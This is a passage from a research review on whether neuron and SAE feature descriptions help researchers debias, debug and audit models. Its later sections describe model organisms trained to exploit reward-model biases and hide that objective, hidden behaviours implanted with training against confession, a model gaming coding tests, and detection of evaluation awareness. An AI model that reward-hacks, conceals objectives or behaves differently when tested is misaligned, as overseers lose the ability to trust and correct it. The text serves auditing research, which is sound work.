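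*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) has since cast doubt on the measure. Chanin generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 SAEs on them, and built a perfect SAE by copying the true features. When the test ablated ten features, the perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. When it ablated 500, SAEs that recovered the true features better tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64).

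Part of the reason may be that the measure ablates a fixed number of features, with no judgement about each one. If a perfect SAE has exactly one feature for gender, ablating ten removes that feature and nine others, some of which the classifier may need. A person following SHIFT would ablate only the gender feature.

Chanin also found that on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, scores for two of four SAEs fell during training, even with only ten ablations. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the measure, though *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which appeared three months later, still includes it. The audit makes the result about dictionary size less certain, but it doesn't affect the original SHIFT experiment, which measured the accuracy of an actual classifier.

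### Suppressing concepts during training

SHIFT repairs a classifier after training. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) uses a similar idea during fine-tuning to stop a language model from learning to rely on unwanted concepts. Casademunt and colleagues found candidate directions in the model's activations with SAEs or with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which activations vary most. They inspected text that activated these directions to decide which ones represented unwanted concepts, then removed the activations' component along those directions throughout fine-tuning. This makes the model's new behaviour less likely to depend on those concepts.

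The method was tested on three tasks. Two used multiple-choice questions with a spurious feature in the training data. The third was emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method made these answers about ten times rarer, without changing the training data or reducing performance on the task the model was trained for.

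Emergent misalignment is harder to fix by deleting words than the problem in the biographies, because insecure code doesn't contain the harmful opinions that the model later expresses. The researchers had to read the directions to decide which ones to suppress, but they already knew how models trained on this data misbehave, so they knew what kind of concept to look for. As with SHIFT, they interpreted examples themselves, so the experiment is evidence for inspecting a model's internals but only indirect evidence for written descriptions.

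### Choosing features for bias and reward models

Later researchers who used SAE features to remove biases have mostly chosen the features by calculation. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested whether Gemma-2-9B could lose its demographic stereotypes and still recognize demographic information, such as what a name suggests about a person. They compared features chosen for their estimated effect on the output with features chosen because they correlate with the bias. Removing the features chosen for their effect reduced stereotypes about race, gender and profession without making the model worse at recognizing names, but removing the correlated features worked better for bias about education. Neither calculation was best for every bias, so a person reading the features might help to choose between the two lists.

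Reward models are a more practical target. A reward model scores a language model's answers during training, so the language model is likely to pick up any irrelevant preference the reward model has. Many reward models prefer answers with headings and bullet points, even when a plain answer is more accurate. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced this preference without retraining. They had a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and one plain. They scored each SAE feature by its average difference in activation within the pairs, divided by how much that difference varied, and then ablated the ten highest-scoring features.

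Across six reward models, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test on which many reward models do little better than chance because style misleads them. Most of the features associated with formatting were in the second to fourth layers. This fits the finding that SHIFT depended mainly on features for individual words. However, Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers because their SAEs didn't work well on later ones.

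This did not require descriptions, since anyone who suspects that a reward model favours bullet points can produce matching answers with and without them. Searching the features' descriptions for "formatting" or "lists" would make these pairs unnecessary, but 500 pairs take little effort to produce. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) worked in a similar order with models that process images and text. They found features by comparing how often each was active on different inputs, and labelled them automatically afterwards.

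*BiasReducer* (2026) goes further by removing the need to identify features after training. The paper's stated reason is that an ordinary SAE doesn't indicate which of its features represents which attribute. The method starts from a list of attributes that might bias a reward model, such as length, sycophancy and confidence, and trains a network similar to an SAE so that a particular feature represents each one. For example, it uses answers rewritten to be longer or shorter to set which direction of the length feature means "longer".

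Descriptions are another way of making that connection, and they don't require a list of attributes in advance. A reward model may well have preferences that nobody has thought to list. A team could look for them by applying the first two steps of SHIFT to the reward model. It would rank the model's features by their effect on the score, then read the descriptions of the top few hundred and pick out any unrelated to the quality of an answer. The team could then test each suspicion with matched pairs and learn how many were right.

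## Do descriptions help people debug a model?

Debugging starts when someone sees a model give a wrong answer and wants to know why, so that they can fix it. In most of the removal experiments, the researchers already knew which feature was misleading the model and only had to find the units that responded to it. A developer who is debugging also has to find the cause.

Suppose a skin-lesion classifier misses a melanoma. If an influential neuron's description is "skin lesions", the developer learns nothing new, but a description of "blue plasters" would suggest that the classifier will also miss other melanomas next to blue plasters. The developer can check this on new photographs, and a good repair should fix those cases too.

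Descriptions have suggested causes like this in a few published cases, but in each one the researchers were demonstrating their own tool. The best-known studies of whether people can find a fault in a model gave participants explanations other than neuron descriptions.

### Why a model thought 9.11 was bigger than 9.8

In October 2024, Transluce released Monitor, an interface built on the descriptions that Choi and colleagues had written for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Like many language models at the time, Llama would answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8. In Monitor, a user can select the wrong answer and see which neurons contributed most to it. There may be too many to examine one by one, so Monitor groups neurons with similar descriptions. The user can then ablate or strengthen a whole group.

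For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the groups included neurons described as responding to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Both fit the model's error of treating 9.11 as larger, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. When Transluce ablated the Bible-verse neurons, the model answered correctly, and its accuracy on similar comparisons rose.

This is a good example of a description providing information that the error alone didn't. Few people who saw the wrong answer would have thought of the Bible, and without that idea they couldn't have built a dataset to look for the relevant neurons. The successful repair doesn't prove that the explanation is right, though. A neuron that activates most strongly on Bible verses might also activate, more weakly, on any two whole numbers separated by a dot or colon, including software versions, where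 9.11 also comes after 9.8. Ablating it would help whether the confusion came from Bible verses or from this broader pattern.

A developer could test the explanation by asking whether 9.75 is bigger than 9.8. No book of the Bible has 75 verses in its ninth chapter, so if the model makes the same mistake just as often, Bible verses probably don't fully explain it. To find out whether the repair needed the descriptions, the developer could ablate the same number of neurons chosen only for their influence on the wrong answer.

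### Describing groups of neurons by what they do

Neurons with similar descriptions don't necessarily do the same job in a particular answer, so Transluce's later work looks more closely at how neurons contribute to an answer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues traced how Llama answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the most likely next tokens and kept the 257 that contributed most. They then picked 23 of these by hand for their particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

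Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's answer in ways that fitted the groups' names. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Reducing the activation of just one neuron, whose description was about the word "is" in connection with state capitals, made the model name the state instead of the capital in most of 50 similar questions.

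However, the model's original answer was correct and the researchers knew what steps to expect, so they could recognize a neuron described mainly in terms of Houston as part of the "Dallas" group, and one described as responding to words ending in "un" as part of "say Austin". Someone investigating an unexplained error would probably have skipped both. The 23 neurons are also fewer than 10% of those the team had traced. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

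Their next system, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, published in April, automates the sorting and describing:

1. It finds the most influential neurons for each prompt in a set.
2. For each neuron, it records how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely next token.
3. It groups neurons whose records are similar.
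4. Language models write descriptions of each group's inputs and outputs, and the system keeps the ones that best predict the records.

The third step uses two cosine similarities for each pair of neurons, *a* for their inputs and *c* for their effects on the output, with negative values set to zero. ADAG combines them as

similarity = 2*ac* / (*a* + *c*)

and averages the result over the prompts in which both neurons appear. This is the harmonic mean, which is low if either value is low. Two neurons with *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1 get a similarity of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. As a result, neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions rarely end up in the same group.

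ADAG's records can also include words far from where a neuron activates. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, so a description based on a short passage around the strongest activation could miss what caused it.

On the Dallas question, the language models' descriptions predicted a group's inputs about as well as a human expert's did (average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779). They predicted its effects on the output much better (0.812 and 0.648). The language models' scores are for the best of 20 attempts, so the comparison somewhat favors them. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised the probability of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other groups had little effect.

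Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a real fault, in which certain prompts cause Llama to give harmful medical advice. They sorted the neurons into 20 groups and changed the activations of one group at a time. Several groups strongly affected how often the advice was harmful, so ADAG narrowed down where in the model to look.

The labels were less reliable for choosing a repair. One group was labelled "medication safety deflection", which suggests that ablating it would make harmful answers more common, but when Arora and colleagues ablated it, the model gave none in 50 attempts. Ablating another group, whose label was about urgent medication reminders, also eliminated harmful answers. But they concluded that this group seemed to handle instruction-following in general, so removing it permanently might make the model worse at other tasks. They had to ablate the groups to find this out,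 and with only 20 groups, a developer could ablate them all without reading the labels.

### Finding and fixing faults in a skin-cancer classifier

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, present a way to search a network's neurons without first writing a description of each one. SemanticLens collects a neuron's exemplars, crops them to the relevant part and uses a model such as CLIP to turn each crop into a vector. The average of these vectors represents the neuron:

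**v** = the average of *F*(*x*) over the neuron's exemplars *x*

where *F*(*x*) is the vector for one exemplar. Because CLIP puts text in the same space, a user can type a word such as "watermark" and rank the neurons by

score = cos(**q**, **v**) − cos(**q**₀, **v**)

where **q** is the vector for the query and **q**₀ is the vector for an empty query. Subtracting the second term removes similarity that has nothing to do with the word. SemanticLens can also label each neuron with the closest match from a list of concepts supplied by the user, or leave it unlabelled if nothing fits.

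Dreyer and colleagues listed concepts they expected an ImageNet classifier to use in recognizing an ox, such as horns and hooves. They then looked at the exemplars of influential neurons that were left unlabelled because they matched nothing on the list, and found neurons that responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks. To test the effect, they generated images containing some of these features but no ox. One feature alone rarely misled the classifier, but when an image showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, "ox" was among its top five guesses more than half the time.

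Here the labels helped by ruling out neurons that made sense, leaving fewer for a person to examine. The person then identified the problem from images. This method is closer to what a developer needs than a keyword search, because nobody had to think of palm trees in advance.

The team's medical case used a network that distinguishes melanomas from other skin lesions. They supplied several lists of concepts. One was based on the ABCDE rule, which dermatologists use to check for asymmetry, irregular borders, varied colour, large diameter and change over time. Others covered benign lesions and other skin diseases. The last contained irrelevant features, including plasters, rulers and reddened skin, which earlier researchers had reported in such photographs. SemanticLens found neurons for all three, and those for plasters and red skin strongly influenced decisions that a lesion was not melanoma.

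Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the network's second-to-last layer. In the second, they used the neurons' exemplars to find and remove photographs with irrelevant features, then retrained the network while randomly pasting such features onto other photographs. Both repairs slightly improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

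The difference appeared when the team added plasters, rulers or a red tint to clean test images. Removing the neurons made the network only slightly less sensitive to these changes, and a red tint still cut its accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by more than 20%. Only retraining made it much less sensitive. The search was still useful because it helped the team find the photographs to remove from the training data.

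The effect of the red tint also fits poorly with the diagnosis. If the network treats red skin as evidence against melanoma, a red tint should make it miss melanomas, but the tint made it misclassify other lesions. The tint covered the lesion as well as the surrounding skin, so it may have changed the lesion's colour in a way that real redness doesn't. Still, someone relying on the neurons' labels would have predicted the wrong kind of mistake.

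Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, offer a likely reason why removing neurons often isn't enough. Several neurons can respond to the same feature, and one neuron can respond to several features, so a list of "plaster" neurons may leave out some of the network's information about plasters. Their framework can therefore represent the feature as a direction in the network's activations, which may involve many neurons. It works as follows:

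1. Software picks out unusual images or unusual internal features, and developers and medical experts look at them to decide whether the network is relying on something irrelevant.
2. A simple model finds the direction **h** that distinguishes images with the irrelevant feature from those without it.
3. Every image gets a score, **h** · **a**(*x*), where **a**(*x*) is the network's activations on image *x*.
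4. People check the highest-scoring images and correct their labels, and the software recalculates the direction.

The resulting labels can then be used for retraining or another repair. Pahde and colleagues applied the framework to melanoma, abnormalities of the gut, enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and heart disease in electrocardiograms. They report finding irrelevant features in all four, including some they hadn't planted, and reducing their influence.

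This is evidence that looking inside a medical model can help with debugging, but not that written descriptions can. The experts worked from examples, and the direction came from labelled images. A description might save them some time in the first step by suggesting what a group of unusual images has in common. Once they know the problem is plasters, they can use a few photographs of them to find the rest.

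### Explaining errors without looking at neurons

A developer may not need to look inside the model to explain an error. Rott Shaham and colleagues also used their agent, MAIA, to look for images that an ImageNet classifier was likely to get wrong. MAIA had access to the probability that the classifier assigned to a given class. The researchers instructed it to find settings in which this probability was relatively low, or a type of object within the class for which it was relatively high. MAIA generated images to test its ideas.

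The experiment was exploratory and found only broad categories of failure. For some classes, such as flagpoles, the classifier behaved much the same on all the images. Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA's failure to find a problem isn't evidence that there is none. They also found that the image generator sometimes failed to follow instructions, so a low probability could be due to a bad picture rather than a fault in the classifier.

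Its successor, SAIA, checks its conclusions more systematically. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) gave SAIA a model and an object to investigate. In one example, SAIA first concluded that a model recognized teddy bears mainly in educational settings. A language model then wrote prompts for two sets of images, one with teddy bears in such settings and one with them elsewhere. The model's scores didn't match the prediction. They were highest for images in which a child was interacting with the bear, and SAIA used this to form a better hypothesis. It can repeat the process up to ten times, but usually stops after two to four rounds.

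To evaluate SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models with known dependencies, for example on an object's colour, its background or the gender of the person wearing it. SAIA did better than agents that didn't check their conclusions, and further rounds generally improved its explanations. In existing models, it found that CLIP recognized teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector trained for autonomous driving, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

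The crosswalk finding is useful to a developer because it predicts that the detector is more likely to miss people who cross elsewhere. But a lower score doesn't always mean a missed pedestrian, so the developer would still have to measure how often it does. The explanation is in plain language, but it describes the behaviour of the whole model, and SAIA produced it using only the model's scores. Neuron descriptions would be worth using for the same job only if they found causes that an agent like SAIA misses, or found the same causes more efficiently.

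### Can people find the fault?

Several studies have had people judge neuron descriptions, which is different from using them to debug a model. In one of the MAIA experiments, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the true behaviour of an artificial neuron and chose which of two descriptions matched it better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to a human expert's 53% of the time. This shows that people could tell which descriptions were more accurate when they already knew the neuron's true behaviour, which a developer debugging a model wouldn't know.

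Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 200 workers, but showed them exemplars instead of descriptions. In one task, each worker saw three sets of images, two from the same neuron and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. They were right 85.6% of the time, compared with over 97% for a calculation based on the similarity of the images' vectors. The workers may have been rushing, but the result still suggests that software could do some of the sorting that people do when they compare neurons.

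In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues studied a task much closer to debugging. They added artificial signals to training images so they would know which models relied on a spurious feature. They tested three kinds of explanation: maps of the image regions that influenced the model's answer, measures of how much the model relied on a concept chosen by the user, and lists of influential training examples.

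In a user study, Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned practitioners to two groups and told only one group that there might be spurious signals. They conclude that the explanations they tested can reveal a model's reliance on a spurious signal if the signal is visible and the user knows about it in advance. When the signal was unknown, none of the methods could detect it conclusively. Signals that don't appear as a distinct object, such as a blurred background, were especially difficult to detect.

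*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more favourable to some of these methods. It compares explanations of models that rely on a spurious feature with explanations of models that don't, and finds that the explanations contain more information about the difference than earlier work had suggested. But software computes this measure, and it can detect differences across many explanations that a person looking at one explanation of one model might miss.

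Neither paper tested neuron descriptions, so the disappointing results may not apply to them. A description can name the property a network is using, such as a skin lesion's colour, texture or shape, whereas a map only highlights the lesion. But users who don't suspect a feature may ignore it even when a description names it clearly. A direct test of whether the text helps would give one group of practitioners neuron descriptions and another only the exemplars, without telling either group what is wrong with the model.

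The benchmark by Casper and colleagues, in which people try to identify triggers planted in a network, is close to such a test. The triggers included small patches, changes of style and ordinary objects. The team first tried 16 methods that highlight the influential parts of an image, but these often failed to pick out the trigger even on images that contained it. Tools that generate images did better. However, people in this test chose from a list of options, which a developer rarely has, so the scores probably overstate how often people would find the cause of a real error.

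The benchmark would be particularly hard for descriptions written from exemplars. If a trigger doesn't appear in the images used to find the exemplars, the description is unlikely to mention it, even if it fits the neuron's other activations well. An agent that generates its own images could try ones that the original collection lacks, but it would still have to think of the trigger or come across it by chance.

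## Do descriptions help auditors find what a model hides?

A developer debugging a model has at least one wrong answer to explain, but an auditor may start with only the model and a general worry, for instance that it secretly favours one country's interests. In published tests, descriptions of individual units have mostly added little to audits, although they seem well suited to them because people can read descriptions without knowing in advance what they are looking for. They did help when researchers had trained the SAE on the same documents that gave the model its hidden behaviour, but an auditor often won't have those documents. A newer method, which describes a model's whole internal state at one token, has done better, but its success rates are still low.

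### Face neurons in anonymized models

Some image datasets have blurred faces so that models trained on them won't learn about particular people. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN to check whether such models still develop neurons for faces. They described the same neurons in 12 classifiers trained on a blurred version of ImageNet and in the corresponding classifiers trained on the ordinary version. They then searched the descriptions for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", and looked at the exemplars of every neuron that matched.

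They counted 213 face neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in the models trained on blurred images, or about 18 and 12 per model. Several of the 142 responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. None of the search terms mentioned gender or ethnicity, so this finding comes closest to an unexpected discovery.

The audit showed that blurring reduces the number of face neurons without eliminating them. Hernandez and colleagues didn't ablate these neurons or measure their effect on the output, so the audit doesn't show that the models use faces to classify images. A neuron can respond to something and barely affect accuracy, as Bai and colleagues found when they ablated two-fifths of a layer and accuracy stayed the same. A neuron that responds to faces in general also doesn't show that the model has learned anything about a particular person, which was the original privacy concern.

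The counts also depend on MILAN's wording. Inspecting the matches by hand removes neurons that MILAN wrongly described as responding to faces, but it can't recover face neurons that MILAN described in other words. MILAN described one neuron as "athletes" when a human annotator had written "the crowd", and the search would have missed a face neuron with a description like that. As with the text neurons, the team could instead have compared activations on photographs with and without faces.

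### A model with a hidden objective

Nobody could say how many face neurons the audit had missed, because nobody knew how many there were. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues avoided this problem with an auditing game. One group of researchers trains a model organism, which is a model with a known hidden behaviour, and teams that don't know the behaviour try to find it.

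The model was a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which later used the same model, describes its training. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a fake University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, a team had to discover the objective behind all the odd behaviour, not just a symptom such as the liking for chocolate. The objective was to get high scores by exploiting the supposed errors of reward models.

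According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams succeeded. Inspecting SAE features was one of several techniques the teams used. Their successes don't show how much the features contributed, because auditors differ in skill and nobody can play the same auditing game twice.

AI agents can play the game as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) had an agent play it by chatting with the model, searching its training data and using interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the team ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools and came to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by chatting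 with the model. The team found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. They had also developed the agent on this game, so its success rate may be higher than on a new one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about the fake paper, but failed with one trained on a corpus that lacked those documents. The SAE may have been mainly a roundabout way to search the training data. If so, an auditor who has the data could search it directly, and one who doesn't would get little from the features.

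A replication gives some reason to be more optimistic. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to have a similar objective and analyzed it with an existing SAE that had not been trained on the documents. They ranked features by total activation on the token that marks the start of the model's answer, and examined the top 20. One was active when the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending films or by writing numbers with needless decimals. It was also active on the documents about the fake paper.

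The feature's description might not have revealed any of this. In the original Llama model, the feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical text, but also to text about machine learning. A description based on those examples would probably mention chemistry, and an auditor looking through 20 descriptions could easily skip the feature. The researchers found the feature's role by checking where it was active in the new model's answers. They didn't run a game, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team win. Their result suggests that an auditor shouldn't rely on descriptions written before a model's last round of training.

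### AuditBench and the gap between tools and agents

AuditBench provides a much broader test, with 56 model organisms based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Each behaviour comes in four versions. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted it with either example conversations or documents that describe it, then trained the model not to confess. For that training, they used either ordinary fine-tuning on answers that reveal nothing or KTO, which also penalized answers that confessed.

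The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The team ran it 16 times on each model with each tool. The table gives some of the average success rates.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Success rate |
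| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue a plain text, with a helper model that writes varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Letting the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts and summaries from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
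| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE tool tests descriptions fairly directly, because the agent had to rely on descriptions of the features. The tool ran 50 general prompts through the model, took the 50 most active features at each token, and discarded tokens where these had no common theme. It helped little on any of the four types of model. On average, the five tools that use a model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then fine-tuned not to confess, but made the agent slightly worse on models trained with KTO.

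In the best case for SAEs, the hidden behaviour was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. Features related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about AI policy, and it kept asking until the bias showed. Supporters of descriptions hope for this kind of result, since nothing else had pointed the agent to the subject. However, an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to success in 14 runs, and two tools that only prompt the model led to success in 15. Sheshadri and colleagues had also used this model to develop their tools, so the results may overstate how well they all work.

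In another case, a relevant description did not help. The model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected answers to the tests. The SAE found a feature described as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for the cheating.

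Sheshadri and colleagues call this kind of failure a tool-to-agent gap. While developing the tools, they used a simpler test that only checked whether a tool's output was informative about the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test didn't always make the agent more successful. Agents often neglected useful tools, and never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Tools could also distract them. Agents that read the other agent's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Even when an agent had relevant evidence, it still had to think of the right hypothesis.

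An accuracy score could confirm that the programming feature's description was correct, but, like this test, it couldn't show that a reader would think of cheating. A better auditor might have made the connection, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how researchers package a tool may matter less as agents improve. AuditBench also used only one set of SAE descriptions from one layer, so it can't show whether better descriptions would have helped.

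### Reducing the number of descriptions

The number of features is another obstacle. According to Anthropic's interpretability journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them concerned with grammar or word choice. If an answer has 500 tokens and 50 features are active at each, an auditor has 25,000 activations to consider. Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme tried averaging the model's internal state over the whole answer before applying an SAE, which would leave about 50 in this example. Monitor's grouping of neurons serves the same purpose.

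An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can concentrate on what has changed, which is called model diffing. Anthropic compares it to software that shows programmers the 50 lines that have changed in a program of a million. Neurons are easy to compare because ordinary fine-tuning changes a model's weights but not its architecture, so every neuron has a counterpart in the original. An auditor could run the same texts through both versions, rank the neurons by how much their activations differ, and read only the descriptions of the highest-ranked ones. Those descriptions should come from the fine-tuned model, or they could mislead the auditor in the same way as the "chemistry" feature in Llama. Diffing also can't reveal a problem that both versions share.

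### Describing a whole activation instead of a unit

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. For each token it examines, an NLA writes a new text describing **h**, the long list of numbers that the model passes from one layer to the next at that token. The method doesn't divide the model into units such as neurons, whose descriptions are the same for every input.

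An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under investigation. The first, the verbalizer, takes **h** and writes an explanation *z*. The second, the reconstructor, sees only *z* and tries to work out **h**. Training reduces the reconstruction error:

error = the average of ‖**h** − *R*(*z*)‖²

where *R*(*z*) is the reconstructor's output. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

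*FVE* = 1 − error / (the average of ‖**h** − **h̄**‖²)

where **h̄** is the average of **h** over many tokens. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

This objective does not require the text to make sense, and in some early runs the text degenerated into gibberish. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, which produced an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions, then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. To check whether the explanations relied on a private code, the researchers paraphrased them or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

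The explanations still contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of such errors stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstructions improved. As with accuracy scores, a better result on the training measure doesn't guarantee that any particular statement is true. General themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that didn't. The researchers could measure this only for claims about the input text, because nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way.

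To test NLAs on the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a new agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text, without the documents about the fake paper. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with no access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools.

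In a typical win, the agent got the model to show one of its quirks, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and then read the NLA's explanations of that answer. Some explanations described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model biases. The SAE had features for individual quirks, including chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. A better description method couldn't have fixed this, because there was no such feature to describe. The NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model, so its weights already contained what the model had learned from the documents.

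The benefit of an NLA also depended on which training data the agent could search. It helped agents that could search all the data, but not those that could search only the data from the first stage. Agents with only the first-stage data usually searched for "reward model" and found the fake paper almost at once. NLAs mainly helped agents connect the quirks to a common cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of quirks they found. The layer mattered too, because an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

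Part of the measured success may come from a change in grading. The team thought the earlier rubric undervalued evidence from inside the model, so it extended the rubric to give such evidence more credit. The change is reasonable, since an auditor without the training data can't quote from it, but it makes these success rates hard to compare with the earlier 13% and 42%.

### What NLAs found in Claude Opus 4.6

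Anthropic also used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a model in which nobody had planted anything for auditors to find. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one example, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five transcripts, each of which switched to a different language, the explanations mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it and hardly mentioned any other foreign language.

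This made the researchers suspect that some of the training data paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they found such data when they looked. The strange answers were visible from the start, so this was partly debugging, but the explanations suggested a cause that the answers alone did not. A program that flags training examples whose prompt and answer are in different languages could have found the same data, but someone would first have had to think of running it.

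In a second case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and then relied on it instead of the tool's result. Described SAE features helped to confirm this. When the researchers traced the features' influence on the answer, they found that one for numbers ending in 91 outweighed another for numbers ending in 92.

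The audit also looked for signs that the model treats a situation as a test without saying so, since it might behave differently in real use. The researchers generated explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. Anthropic reports that they flagged 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.

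A flag needs only one explanation out of 50, so these percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. If one explanation in 1,000 referred to an evaluation by mistake, about 5% of transcripts would get a flag. The low figure for ordinary conversations suggests that such mistakes are rare, at least on everyday text. The method can also miss real cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer transcripts than a simple check for the model openly mentioning that it was being tested. Comparisons between conditions are more convincing. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, the number of flags fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried.

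The compute NLAs require limits how widely auditors can use them. Each explanation takes hundreds of tokens. At 300 tokens each, explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens. Neuron descriptions take much less compute to reuse, because a team writes them once and can consult them for any number of transcripts.

### Are model organisms realistic?

All of these results except the face audit and the work on Claude Opus 4.6 come from models with planted behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting matters. They trained 61 model organisms from two small language models of about a billion parameters each. The behaviours were harmless: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in discussions of military topics.

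The team used seven training methods. Six add the behaviour to a finished model, using example conversations, documents or pairs of better and worse answers, each with or without unrelated data mixed in. The seventh, which the team considers more realistic, works the behaviour into the data for one stage of the model's original training. A behaviour that appears more often is easier to detect, so the team adjusted the training until the versions of each model organism showed it about equally often. AuditBench didn't control for how often the behaviour appeared.

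The interpretability tools' success still varied widely between versions, and the easiest version for one tool wasn't always the easiest for another. The models produced by the more realistic method were usually among the hardest to interpret. Mixing in unrelated data, which had made detection harder in earlier work, had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

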